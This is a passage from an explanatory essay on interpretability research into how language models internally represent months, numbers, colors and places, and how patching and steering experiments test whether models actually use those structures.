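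The model could instead treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February. Both methods give the same answer, but they produce different internal states. On a twelve-step circle, 14 and 2 are the same point, so a state that records only that point can't distinguish 14 from 2.

| Experiment | If the model turns around the circle | If it adds and then converts |
|---|---|---|
| Move the state for "6+8=" into another month question | No particular month | February |
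| Move the state for "six months after August" into another sum | 2 at most | 14 |
| Compare "six months after August" with "one month after January" | Same state | Different states, for 14 and 2 |
| Ask questions that pass December | No harder than others | Harder, if the conversion is unreliable |

### What the patches showed

In Llama, the number of months reaches the prompt's final token in layer 15, and the starting month arrives by layer 18. The small network in layer 18 then combines them. Right after this step, Feucht and colleagues could swap the answers of two prompts with an interchange accuracy of 85 percent for months and 98 percent for weekdays.

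They then looked for circles in the first five principal components, as Engels and colleagues had done. At the month's token, they found the ring of starting months throughout the layers. At the final token, they couldn't reliably find a ring of answers until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer had begun to form. This evidence is only suggestive, because a ring could lie outside those five components.

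Something similar may be true of SmolLM3, another open model. In *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, Serval (2026) fitted operators that shift a weekday's state by a set number of days. At the answer position, these operators followed the seven-day cycle but changed the model's answers only from about layer 22 onward. Serval doesn't regard them as the model's own mechanism.

The patches between tasks are much better evidence. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the subspace for the answer in each task separately. They then combined the subspaces for two tasks and copied the model's state in the combined subspace from one task's prompt to the other's. The search did not optimize for transfer between tasks, so its freedom to choose a subspace doesn't explain why the patches worked.

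Moving the state for "6+8=" into a month question at layer 18 made the model answer "February". Such patches worked at least 40 percent of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months the success rate was about as high as the model's accuracy on ordinary questions. The patch didn't make the model answer month questions with "14", so it wasn't just promoting the word for the sum.

In the other direction, patching the state for "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer "14" (8 for August plus 6). Month questions with totals of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but their states produced different numbers. The patch produced the predicted total in more than 60 percent of cases and never made a month more probable.

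That figure includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds place in calendar questions because those questions never require it.

They also patched from month questions that the model had answered wrongly. One was "twenty months after October", where the total is 30 and the answer is June. In 63 percent of these patches, the model produced the correct total. This is close to the success rate for month questions in general, which suggests that most of the wrong answers came from converting the total to a month, not from the addition.

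The model's ordinary mistakes fit this account. If it were turning around a circle, passing December should make no difference, but it answered every month question correctly when the total was 12 or less and only 55 percent when the total was higher. Some of that gap comes from intervals longer than a year. Even for intervals of up to twelve months, though, the published percentages imply that the model got all 66 questions right when the total stayed within 12 and about 52 of 78 when it didn't.

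These mistakes are weaker evidence than the patches. The Llama 3 8B model that Engels and colleagues tested missed only one month question, although 78 of the questions required counting past December. They worded the question differently and considered only valid months as answers, so the difficulty may depend on the model, the prompt or the scoring.

### Numbers on several circles

The states for 6, 8 and 14 also involve circles, but of numbers rather than months. To place a whole number n on a circle with period T, we turn by 360° × n/T. A circle with period 10 puts 4, 14 and 24 at the same point, so it records the last digit. A circle with period 2 records only whether the number is odd or even. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same experiments by the research company Goodfire, compares placing a number on several circles to storing it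 as a set of remainders.

We can add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle and dropping full turns.

| Period | Angle for 6 | Angle for 8 | Sum of the angles | Angle for 14 | Angle for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 288° | 144° |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 144° | 72° |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 50.4° | 7.2° |
| 12 (months) | 180° | 240° | 60° | 60° | 60° |

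The numbers 2 and 14 fall at different points on the circles with periods 5, 10 and 100, but at the same point on the circle of months. The circle with period 100 is enough to identify any number from 0 to 99, but neighboring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error would change the answer. On the circle with period 2, neighbors are 180° apart.

These circles would lead us to expect the answers of 114. Feucht and colleagues found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, all of which divide 100, so 14 and 114 share a point on every circle. With a circle of twelve, the model would instead confuse 14 with 2 and 26.

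Earlier studies found such features in ordinary arithmetic. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of number tokens. Models trained from scratch were worse at addition, but giving them a pretrained model's embeddings fixed the problem. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) found a separate circle for each decimal digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Moving a digit five places around its circle often changed the number accordingly.

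Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave the fullest account. They modeled the activation for a number a as

h(a) = C[a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), …],

continuing with periods 10 and 100, where C is a fitted matrix. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call this shape a generalized helix. To test it, they ran GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on one sum and replaced the activation for the first number with the helix's point for another number. They measured how much this raised the logit of the new correct answer, taking the best layer for each method.

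| What they inserted | Rise in the correct answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The whole activation | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix captures most of the information the model needs about the number. Inserting a helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. This experiment shows that later layers can read a number from the helix, but a lookup table whose labels lay on a helix would also pass the test.

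To show that the model adds with the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at the final token, where a helix for the answer a + b sometimes fit the activations better than 27 principal components did. The neurons responded mainly to a and b in layers 14 to 18, and mainly to the sum from layer 19 on. They couldn't isolate the step that turns the two angles into one, and the answer helix had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. GPT-J's representation of numbers also includes more than the helix, since nine principal components worked better for multiplication by 1.5 and for division by 5 without a remainder.

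### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for these circles on plain sums, then used them at layer 18 to steer the model's answers to calendar questions. For "four months after March", the total is 7, so setting the circles to 6 should change the answer from "July" to "June". In all four tasks, the most probable answer, averaged over prompts, usually moved to the target. A preference for certain words can't easily explain this, because the probes were fitted without any month names.

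They also found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the layer's neurons, whose output pointed strongly into the answer subspace for addition. As the sum increases, each neuron fires with one of the six periods and writes to the circle with the same period. The table gives accuracy for intervals within one cycle.

| Task | Normal | 28 neurons off | All other neurons in layer 18 off | Guessing |
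|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

In the control in the fourth column, switching off more than 99 percent of the layer's neurons did much less harm than switching off these 28, so the number of neurons removed doesn't explain the damage.

The neurons also suggest how the model adds angles. The position of a sum on a circle depends on products, since

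cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

Each neuron in Llama's small networks computes two weighted sums of the activation, applies a simple nonlinear function to one of them and multiplies the two results. In 17 of the 28 neurons for the hours task, one factor depended mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the interval. In one neuron with period 5, the first factor was large for starting hours divisible by five, and the second was large for intervals of 1, 6, 11 and so on. Together, the neurons with the same period point to the right place on their circle.

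It would be hard to do this with a table of separate answers, because 28 neurons are far too few to handle all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 1 to 100 one by one. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons for odd and even, probability moved from the right month to its neighbors, as expected if the model had lost the circle that best separates neighboring months.

### Gaps in the account

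These results all come from one model, and the steering is less convincing than the patches. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, and results varied widely between prompts. Steering worked for most targets in "seven months after January" but largely failed in "three months after January". For this reason, Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

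Weekdays are harder to number than months because they have no agreed first day. When the researchers patched weekdays into sums, the totals were four higher than expected if Monday is 1, so they counted Monday as 5. For steering, they got the best results by counting Saturday as 0. These choices are more compatible than they look, because the weekday steering used only periods 2, 5 and 10. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10 and the next Monday is 12. On each of those periods, 10 falls at the same point as 0, and 12 at the same point as 2.

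Nobody has yet worked out how the model converts 14 to February. With the 28 neurons off, it still answered 37 percent of the month questions correctly, so other components must contribute. One of them could use the month circle. If so, the model with those neurons off should be as accurate on questions that run past December as on those that don't, which would be easy to check.

The adder also doesn't guarantee correct answers. Queloz and Beckmann argue that if the model keeps using the adder and the adder controls the output, we can expect correct answers to addition problems in different forms. That condition often isn't met. Accuracy on months fell from 81 to 51 percent when the question was about a birthday, and to 19 percent when it was about a pregnant woman's due date.

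### Reading a month and calculating with it

Engels and colleagues had moved the starting month around its circle and obtained the answers that arithmetic predicts. They took this as evidence that such circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. But their result is also compatible with the adder. If we move April's state to August's place, later layers can read "August", convert it to 8 and add the interval. The answer would then change as predicted even if no step used the fact that August is next to July.

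The model needs only twelve distinguishable states to read a month, and their arrangement doesn't matter. Moving a state to another month's position therefore tests whether the model reads the state, but not whether it uses the relations among the states to calculate. The month circle can thus pass the earlier tests of effect and target even if its layout fails the test of causal sensitivity for this task.

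Two of the neurons in layer 18 track odd and even, so they need a signal that alternates from month to month. A weighted sum of a month's two coordinates on the circle can't provide one, because it always has the form A cos(30° × m − φ), where m is the month's number, and so rises and falls only once a year. The model must either convert the position on the circle in an earlier layer or store the month's number elsewhere in the activation. At least some conversion seems possible, since moving the day or month on the circle worked in early layers even when Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest of the activation.

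The model does the arithmetic using a different structural correspondence, which maps the months to the numbers from 1 to 12 and preserves addition. Moving forward b months from month a corresponds to adding the angles for a and b. If we shuffled the numbers around their circles without changing the neurons, the angles would no longer add up correctly, which is good evidence of causal sensitivity.

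There is also some evidence that the model's success depends on how well its numbers match the calendar. Ordinary numbers match it only until December, after which the months repeat and the numbers keep growing. The model made no mistakes on months up to December. Past December, it had to correct for the mismatch and often failed. To test this directly, we would have to distort the number circles by small, known amounts and check whether the errors grow with the distortion.

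Llama may not be the only model that uses ordinary numbers for months. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports an attention head that continues sequences of numerals and number words. Given a month, the head produces the next rank rather than the next month.

### Could the circle have another job?

Feucht and colleagues studied only questions about adding forward. They didn't test "four months before July" or the number of months between two dates, so the model may still use the circle for those. A model can also have a circle without using it, because similar shapes can arise from statistical regularities in text, as Gupta and colleagues point out. They looked for other uses of the weekday ring and found none, though they didn't test whether the model uses the distances between whole days.

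A good test would use a question with different answers on the circle and the number line, such as "Which is closer to January in the calendar, December or March?" December is one step from January on the circle but eleven by number, while March is two steps away on both. If a model with a working month circle answers "December", moving December's state back three places to September should change the answer to "March". Moving all three months by the same amount should not change the answer.

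A model could also answer correctly by subtracting month numbers and allowing for the end of the year, so we would have to change the circle and the number features separately. Suppose we give "December" September's position on the circle but leave its number features at 12, in a layer where the model has already computed both. If the answer about closeness changes to "March" while the answer to "What month is one month after December?" is still "January", the model uses the circle to judge closeness but not to add months. If we then change the number features to 9 and leave the circle alone, the second answer should become "October" and the first should stay "December". If closeness follows the number features instead, the model doesn't use the circle for closeness either.

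## Testing colors

Researchers have been comparing language models' internal representations with color space for longer than with the other structures covered here. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues compared models' representations of color words with CIELAB, and others have since made similar comparisons with newer models. But few researchers have changed a model's internal representation of color to see how its answers change.

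### Steering through the hues

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes one such experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers gave the model about 900 prompts of the form "The hex code … is for the color". A hex code is a six-character label that web designers use to specify a color, such as FFA500 for orange. The layer 19 activations at the last token formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it and lightness as another dimension.

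To steer, they sorted the prompts by hue into 5 to 10 equal bins and averaged the activations in each bin, keeping enough principal components to cover 90 percent of the variance. They then moved in small straight steps from each average to the next. At each step, they added the current point's offset from the overall average to the activation of a single base prompt and recorded the probabilities of seven next words: red, orange, yellow, green, blue, indigo and purple.

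Bhalla and colleagues say that the model's outputs changed smoothly and predictably, and they show this in a figure. The experiment supports the effect prediction. But they don't give a success rate, a measure of smoothness or a comparison with random pushes, so we can't tell how reliably the model named the intended color.

It is also weak evidence about order, because the path ran through the hue averages in sequence, as the curve of Wurgaft and colleagues ran through the days. The edit was at the token just before the color name, and by layer 19 the activation there may already hold some of the answer, as it did for weekdays in the same model.

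The base prompt's color could also interfere, because the method adds a new color without removing the old one. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that strengthening the features for blue had no visible effect in an image generator asked for a red apple. The apple turned blue only when the researchers also suppressed the features for red, and then in only three of five runs. Bhalla and colleagues chose a base prompt near the middle of the surface. Its color would interfere little if it were close to gray, but the middle of the hue scale is cyan.

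### Colors or digits?

A hex code gives a color's amounts of red, green and blue, in that order, each as a two-digit base-16 number from 0 to 255. FFA500, for example, means 255 red, 165 green and 0 blue. A model could store these three amounts but no information about which colors look alike.

It would still have a ring of hues. Imagine all the colors in a cube, with the amounts of red, green and blue (R, G and B) as its three axes. If we stand the cube on its black corner, with white at the top, and look down from above, the other six corners form a hexagon in the order red, yellow, green, cyan, blue, magenta. The angle of a color around the black–white axis is

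hue = atan2(√3(G − B), 2R − G − B),

which gives 0° for red, 60° for yellow and 120° for green. The bowl's curvature would need another explanation, but the ring and the lightness dimension could come straight from the digits.

Arranging colors by perceived similarity gives a different layout. Cyan (00FFFF) and magenta (FF00FF) each differ from blue (0000FF) by 255 in one amount, so they are equally far from it in the cube. In CIELAB, magenta is 58 units from blue and cyan is 169. CIELAB is less accurate for large differences than for small ones, but this gap is large enough to be useful. If the model's surface reflects the digits, its averages for cyan and magenta should be about equally far from blue. If it reflects perceived similarity, cyan should be much farther away. Bhalla and colleagues could check this without new steering.

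They also trained sparse autoencoders on 500 million tokens of general text and grouped the features that tend to fire together or to exclude one another. One group matched the color surface, which suggests that the surface isn't peculiar to their prompts. But the text came from The Pile, which includes a lot of computer code, where hex codes are common.

### Color words without codes

Unlike color codes, words like "red" and "orange" don't contain numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. If the model's activations for these words are laid out like perceived colors, it must have learned the layout from how people write about colors. Some of that writing pairs color names with codes, so the codes could still have influenced the layout indirectly, but the model can't read them from the prompt.

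*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compares how six models, including Llama 3.1 8B, represent descriptions such as "dark green" and "dull teal" with how CIELAB arranges the same colors. The score is 1 when the similarities between colors inside the model match those in CIELAB perfectly, and near 0 when the colors are shuffled. On samples of 122 English descriptions, Llama scored 0.24 at layer 0, before any computation, and 0.14 at the last layer.

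Descriptions that contained a basic color term scored much higher, peaking at 0.36 in Llama compared with 0.09 for the rest. Loyola and colleagues think that basic terms call up standard color categories. A simpler explanation is that descriptions such as "dark green" and "light green" share a word. The researchers averaged the activations over each description's tokens, so any two descriptions containing "green" would be similar at layer 0 even if the model didn't represent color at all. A cleaner test would use only single-word names.

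They also trained probes to sort the descriptions into warm and cool colors. The probe for Llama was right 95 percent of the time at layer 4. They leave interventions to future work. Given the decline with depth, the best place to steer a color word is probably at the word itself in an early layer, rather than at the end of the prompt in layer 19.

### Swapping a color in an image

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) replaced colors in the activations of Chameleon-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. Each image showed two of four colors: red, green, blue and black. From a certain layer upward, the researchers overwrote the activations for one color's part of the image with the difference between the output weights for two words, such as "green" minus "red". Then they asked the model which two colors were in the image.

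They counted an edit as successful only if the model named both the new color and the one they hadn't edited. This controls well for word promotion, because a vector that made the model say "green" regardless of position should have made it get the other color wrong too. With the best starting layer, more than 80 percent of the 48 edits succeeded.

That is good evidence for the target prediction, but a lookup table with four labels would produce the same result. No color in the set lies between two others, so the experiment can't test order or distance. The model may also have treated the inserted vector as a word and copied it into the answer. Wu, Yu and colleagues considered questions that would help rule this out, such as which country's flag has the two colors, but Chameleon couldn't answer them even without an edit. It also couldn't reliably recognize other colors.

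A model can represent a color separately from its name. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on CLIP, which matches images with text, using pictures of color words printed in colored ink. Shifting CLIP's internal representation of a picture toward another ink color succeeded in only 37 percent of cases, whereas shifting the ink and the word together always succeeded. A vector made from a color word may therefore change the model's representation of the printed word more than its representation of the ink color.

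Other edits treat all color words as one group. In an example from *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), suppressing the group turned "a pink sweater" into "a sweater" in an image caption. This kind of edit doesn't test whether the model uses the relations among colors.

| Prediction | Bhalla and colleagues, hues | Wu, Yu and colleagues, colors in images |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Yes, but shown only in a figure | Yes |
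| Target | Shown in a figure, not scored | Yes, more than 80% at best |
| Order | Shown, but the path followed the hue averages | Not tested |
| Distance | Not tested | Not tested |
| Transfer | Not tested | Not tested |

### From red to yellow

A better test would start with a sentence such as "The scarf is red" and move the activation for "red" in a straight line toward the average activation for "yellow". We would leave "orange" out of all the fitting. If the model outputs "orange" as the scarf's color partway along the line, we can't have caused this by fitting the path to pass through orange.

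CIELAB also predicts where orange should appear. The coordinates below (lightness, green to red, blue to yellow) come from the standard web colors.

- Red: (53, 80, 67)
- Orange: (75, 24, 79)
- Yellow: (97, −22, 94)

In CIELAB, red is 61 units from orange, orange is 53 from yellow, and red is 114 from yellow. Orange is therefore almost exactly on the straight line from red to yellow, 54 percent of the way along. In the cube of red, green and blue amounts, it is 65 percent of the way along. If we move the activation from red to yellow in equal steps, "orange" should be most probable near 54 percent if the model's layout follows CIELAB, and near 65 percent if it follows the digits. This comparison is less reliable than the one with cyan and magenta, because people differ in what they call orange.

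To match the step sizes to CIELAB distances, we could fit a writing vector for each of CIELAB's three coordinates, again without using "orange". Twenty equal steps from red to yellow would be 5.7 units each, about two and a half times the smallest difference people notice (2.3 units, according to Loyola and colleagues). The distance prediction fails if steps of the same CIELAB length change the answers by very different amounts in different parts of the color space.

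Researchers who work on image generators can measure the resulting color directly. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) describes changing one internal number at a time and recording how far the color of an object in the image moves in CIELAB. A language model only gives probabilities for color names, and averaging the names' coordinates can mislead in the same way as averaging years. If the model splits its probability about evenly between green and purple, the average is close to gray even if "gray" has no probability.

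### Through gray or around the ring

Green (46, −52, 50) and purple (30, 59, −36) are nearly opposite in hue. Their midpoint is (38, 4, 7), a dark color only 8 units from pure gray. Steering in a straight line should therefore produce "green", then "gray", then "purple". Steering around the ring should produce "blue" on the way in one direction, and "yellow", "orange" and "red" in the other.

Colors have an advantage over weekdays because the center of a hue ring should be gray. If the hues were just arbitrary labels, we would have no reason to expect "gray" halfway between two of them. The center of the weekday ring doesn't correspond to any day, so an odd answer there tells us little.

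The image generator FLUX has the layout that this test looks for. Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Color Subspace*, encoded 400 plain-colored images and found that three dimensions held all the variation in the averaged encodings. Hue ran in a circle around an axis from black to white, and stronger colors lay farther from the axis. They change a color late in image generation by rotating its position around the axis to change hue, moving it toward the axis to weaken it, and shifting it along the axis to change lightness. But FLUX works with images, so these results don't show whether a model trained on text has the same layout.

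On a bowl-shaped surface, a straight line between opposite hues crosses the open space above the bowl, so we should also try a path that passes through the average for gray. "Gray" might also be the model's default whenever the color information is weak. We should check for this, for example by steering from red to white. The halfway point should be pink, not gray.

### Which is closer?

All the tests so far ask for the name of a color, so a table that returns the nearest label could pass them if its labels were laid out like CIELAB. We can detect such a table by asking about similarity. Suppose the prompt says that the cup is red, the bowl is yellow and the scarf is red, and asks whether the scarf is closer in color to the cup or the bowl. We then move only the scarf in the model's color space.

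| Share of the way from red to yellow | CIELAB coordinates | Scarf's color | Closer object, if the model uses distances | Closer object, if it looks up the nearest color name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (53, 80, 67) | Red | Cup | Cup |
| 40% | (71, 39, 78) | Orange | Cup | Bowl |
| 60% | (80, 19, 84) | Orange | Bowl | Bowl |
| 100% | (97, −22, 94) | Yellow | Bowl | Bowl |

If the scarf gets the name of the nearest color, it is orange from about 27 to 77 percent of the way from red to yellow. A table has only one row for orange, so its answer about the cup and the bowl can't change within that range. The table above assumes that the answer in that row is "bowl", since orange is slightly closer to yellow than to red. A model that uses distances should switch from "cup" to "bowl" halfway, while it still calls the scarf orange.

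The answer is "cup" or "bowl", so promoting a color word can't produce it directly. Asking which object is farther away in color should give the opposite answers, which would rule out a vector that simply favors "bowl". We can also leave the scarf at 60 percent, where it is 68 units from the cup and 46 from the bowl, and change the bowl from yellow to green. The bowl is then 85 units from the scarf, so the answer should change back to "cup". If it does, the model is responding to the relation between the two colors and not just to the scarf's color.

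To test success relevance, we can correct a misplaced color, as with Valencia. If the model puts "teal" too close to "purple", we can move teal to its CIELAB position, using other colors to calculate the shift. This should make the model's judgments about teal more accurate. The match between color words and CIELAB is weak in every language model measured so far, so there should be plenty of misplaced colors to try.

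## Is the structure used that of the world or of text?

If someone shifted a large model's internal position for Madrid east and every answer changed to match, including the distance to Naples, the nearest capital and the time of solar noon, we could conclude that the later layers use the positions. We still wouldn't know whether the positions represent places in the world or patterns in text. Writers tend to mention neighboring places together, so Madrid appears with Toledo far more often than with Tromsø. An internal layout that matches Europe therefore also matches the pattern in which European place names occur together, and a model trained only on text has only such patterns to learn from.

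Williams therefore warns that a match with the world can be a side effect. The model may rely on a match between its states and the statistics of words, which themselves match the world. Word statistics are a more plausible explanation for the model's success than distant asteroids were for the frog's, because the frog's match with asteroids was clearly an accident, whereas engineers train the model to predict words. Goldstein and Levinstein make the general point that several sets of things can share one structure, so structure alone doesn't settle which of them a state refers to.

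### How word counts make a circle

Counts of how often pairs of words occur near each other are enough to produce rings of months, timelines and rough maps. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* for word embedding models such as word2vec, which are older, simpler programs that learn one fixed list of numbers per word from these counts.

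Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur in the same short stretch of text, and let Pᵢ measure how common word i is. In effect, the programs learn from a table with the entries

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

An entry is positive if the two words appear together more often than expected by chance, and 0 if they appear together exactly as often as expected. A pattern assigns a number to each word. It is an eigenvector if multiplying the table by it gives the same pattern times a constant λ, called its eigenvalue. Each dimension of the finished embeddings is one eigenvector scaled by √λ, starting with the largest λ.

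For the months, Karkada and colleagues assume that an entry depends only on how far apart two months are, so January and March score the same as June and August. Counts from Wikipedia fit this assumption well. Let C(d) be the score for months d apart, and try the pattern that gives month j the value cos(30° × j). Multiplying the table by it gives, for month i,

Σ C(d) cos(30°(i + d)) = cos(30°i) Σ C(d) cos(30°d) − sin(30°i) Σ C(d) sin(30°d),

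where each sum runs over all twelve gaps around the year. The score is the same d months forward and d months back, so the sines cancel and the last sum is 0. That leaves the original pattern times λ₁ = Σ C(d) cos(30°d), which makes the cosine an eigenvector. The sine is another, with the same λ₁. Together they give month i the coordinates

√(λ₁/6) × (cos 30°i, sin 30°i),

and these points form a circle in calendar order.

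Waves that repeat two to six times a year are eigenvectors too, so the circle stands out only if λ₁ is larger than their eigenvalues, as it is when the scores fall off smoothly. For example, if the score starts at 1 and halves with every month of separation, λ is 1.98 for the yearly wave, 0.98 for the half-yearly one and 0.61 for the one that repeats three times a year. The circle then accounts for 44 percent of the variance among the months. The fastest wave, which repeats six times a year, alternates from one month to the next and might be a source of the odd–even signal that Llama's adding neurons need and the plain circle lacks.

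Years have a beginning and an end, so the same method gives them an open curve with ripples. US states don't lie on an even grid, so Karkada and colleagues computed their patterns numerically, assuming that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two states. The strongest patterns vary slowly across the map, and the researchers found similar ones in word embeddings and in a language model. A linear probe can add up these patterns to recover a coordinate. For an even grid that wraps around, the probe's squared error shrinks at least as fast as roughly 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of dimensions it uses. We would therefore expect a good probe score for places or dates from word co-occurrence counts alone.

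The geometry is also hard to remove. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the table, and the months still formed a ring in the right order. (They left out "May", which is also a verb.) Words like "ski" and "beach" co-occur with particular months, which keeps the months in order. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" couldn't do this. The experiment used word embeddings, so it didn't test any answers that depend on the ring.

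To explain the result, they assume that each word has a season tᵢ and occurs at time of year t with probability P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g is largest at 0. In this model, the word counts have the shape of the calendar because the time of year influences what people write about. The structure of the text is therefore hard to separate from that of the world.

### Where a structure came from and what it does

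Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks whose geometry looks similar but has different origins. One, an autoencoder, received a list of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a chunk of Wikipedia text, compressed the list into about a tenth as many numbers, and rebuilt it. The months formed a ring, with "Christmas" near December. The presence of "December" helped the network rebuild "Christmas", so it did use this closeness, but as a guide to which words occur together. When Prieto and colleagues gave the network more room, it stored the months separately and the ring disappeared.

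Another network learned the compass directions between the 1,000 most populous US cities, such as that Seattle is northwest of Denver. Each pair came up only once, so the network couldn't get a map from how often cities appeared together. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. When the researchers kept only the part of the network's internal representations that encoded coordinates, accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent. When they removed only that part, accuracy fell to 22 percent, about what guessing among four compass directions would give. Training rewarded only correct directions, so the network's map had to match real geography.

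Origin and use go together in both of these networks, but they don't have to. Llama's month ring may well come from word counts, yet Llama uses it to identify the starting month when answering calendar questions. A structure that training produced for one reason can be useful for something else. Karkada and colleagues themselves separate the question of how geometry arises from that of how a model's parts work together to use it. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for a similar mistake, concluding that a model does nothing but predict tokens because that is what its developers trained it to do.

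The spacing between values inside a model can also differ from their spacing in the world. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) prove that if the similarity of two nearby states depends only on the distance between the values they represent, the length of any path along the curve of states is proportional to the length of the matching path through the values. We can therefore measure a model's own scale by measuring length along the curve.

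GPT-2's representations of the years of the twentieth century lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But their spacing followed log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. Distances on this log scale correlated at 0.99 with distances along the curve. On this scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910.

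The stretching may arise because people write more about recent years and draw finer distinctions among them, but Modell and colleagues didn't test this. Their result is hard to reconcile with the assumption that co-occurrence depends only on the interval between two years, because that would make all ten-year steps equally long. But they had passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder and rescaled them, which may have changed the spacing. If the stretching is real, a model that measured intervals along this curve would get many of them wrong.

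### Moving Reno

To find out whether a model relies on its internal layout's fit to the world or to the text, Williams proposes adjusting the layout to fit the world better, then separately adjusting it to fit the word statistics better, and comparing how much each change improves performance. If the model relies on the world's structure, there should be a layer where improving the fit to the world helps more than improving the fit to the text. Loosening the fit the model relies on should also do more harm than loosening the other. The test only works where the world and the text differ in structure.

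Reno, Nevada, is a promising test case. It is farther west (119.8° W) than Los Angeles (118.2° W), though many people assume the opposite because Nevada is east of California. Reno is also closer to Sacramento (about 180 km) than to Las Vegas (about 550 km), but writers may well mention it more often with Las Vegas, Nevada's other famous casino city.

We can turn the word counts into a map with the method of Karkada and colleagues. We take the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence table for cities and fit them to latitude and longitude, leaving Reno out of the fit. Suppose this map puts Reno at 116° west, while the language model's internal position for it is 118°. Reno's true longitude is about 120° west, so moving the model's position 2° west would bring it closer to the true location, while moving it 2° east would bring it closer to the location predicted from word counts.

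| What the model's success depends on | Reno moved to its true position | Reno moved to its word-count position |
|---|---|---|
| The match with geography | Performance improves | Performance gets worse |
| The match with word counts | Performance gets worse | Performance improves |
| Neither, because it uses a table of separate labels | No improvement | No improvement |

If later layers use closeness to guess which names belong together, moving Reno to its true position, farther from Las Vegas, makes some of those guesses worse, which explains the middle row. A result from one city could be a fluke, so the experiment should use the few hundred cities where the two maps differ most. As in the Valencia test, the shifts should come from other cities' activations.

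A single wrong answer about Reno would be weaker evidence on this question. Millière and Buckner suggest checking whether a model's mistakes coincide with wrong internal values, and whether correcting those values corrects the answers. Suppose the model says that Los Angeles is farther west than Reno, a probe finds Reno too far east, and shifting Reno west reverses the answer. That would be good evidence that the internal position caused the mistake. But the position could be wrong either because the model learned Nevada's geography poorly or because its map accurately reflects the word counts.

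Williams uses countries and cities as examples. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with the capital, "Abuja". If a model finds capitals through a relation that matches the real one, moving its state for Australia's capital closer to Canberra should help more than moving it closer to Sydney. The move toward Sydney should help more if the model relies on which names often occur together.

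Even in ordinary text, the most common word after "The capital of Australia is" is surely "Canberra". So a result in favor of "Canberra" rules out simple co-occurrence but not a finer statistic that takes the preceding words into account. Williams means statistics about some important sets of words, and doesn't suggest that models store the frequency of every sequence. Without some such limit, no result could rule out the text structure, because the more context it includes, the closer it comes to a list of the best possible predictions. As with Newman's objection, we have to specify the text structure before the experiment.

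The result also depends on which sentences are tested. Moving the model's internal state for Australia toward Sydney might improve predictions about flights and beaches while worsening predictions about parliament. Williams asks for better performance across the relevant contexts, so the experimenter also has to decide in advance which contexts are relevant.

### What counts as success

Suppose that 60 percent of the people who write about Reno and Los Angeles get their order wrong, and that moving Reno west raises the model's probability for the right answer from 0.3 to 0.7. Scored by truth, the model has improved. Scored by its average loss on what people write, it has got worse, because the loss rises from

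−0.4 ln 0.3 − 0.6 ln 0.7 ≈ 0.70 to −0.4 ln 0.7 − 0.6 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.87.

The 60 percent figure is invented, and the real one may be much lower. People who compare the longitudes of Reno and Los Angeles probably do so because the answer is surprising. The mistake is more likely to appear in passing, as when someone writes about driving "east to Reno" from Los Angeles.

Williams describes a hypothetical case where the two scores disagree. Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads and most people keep writing "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" is then wrong about Poland but right about what people write. We can't say whether it succeeded without knowing its task.

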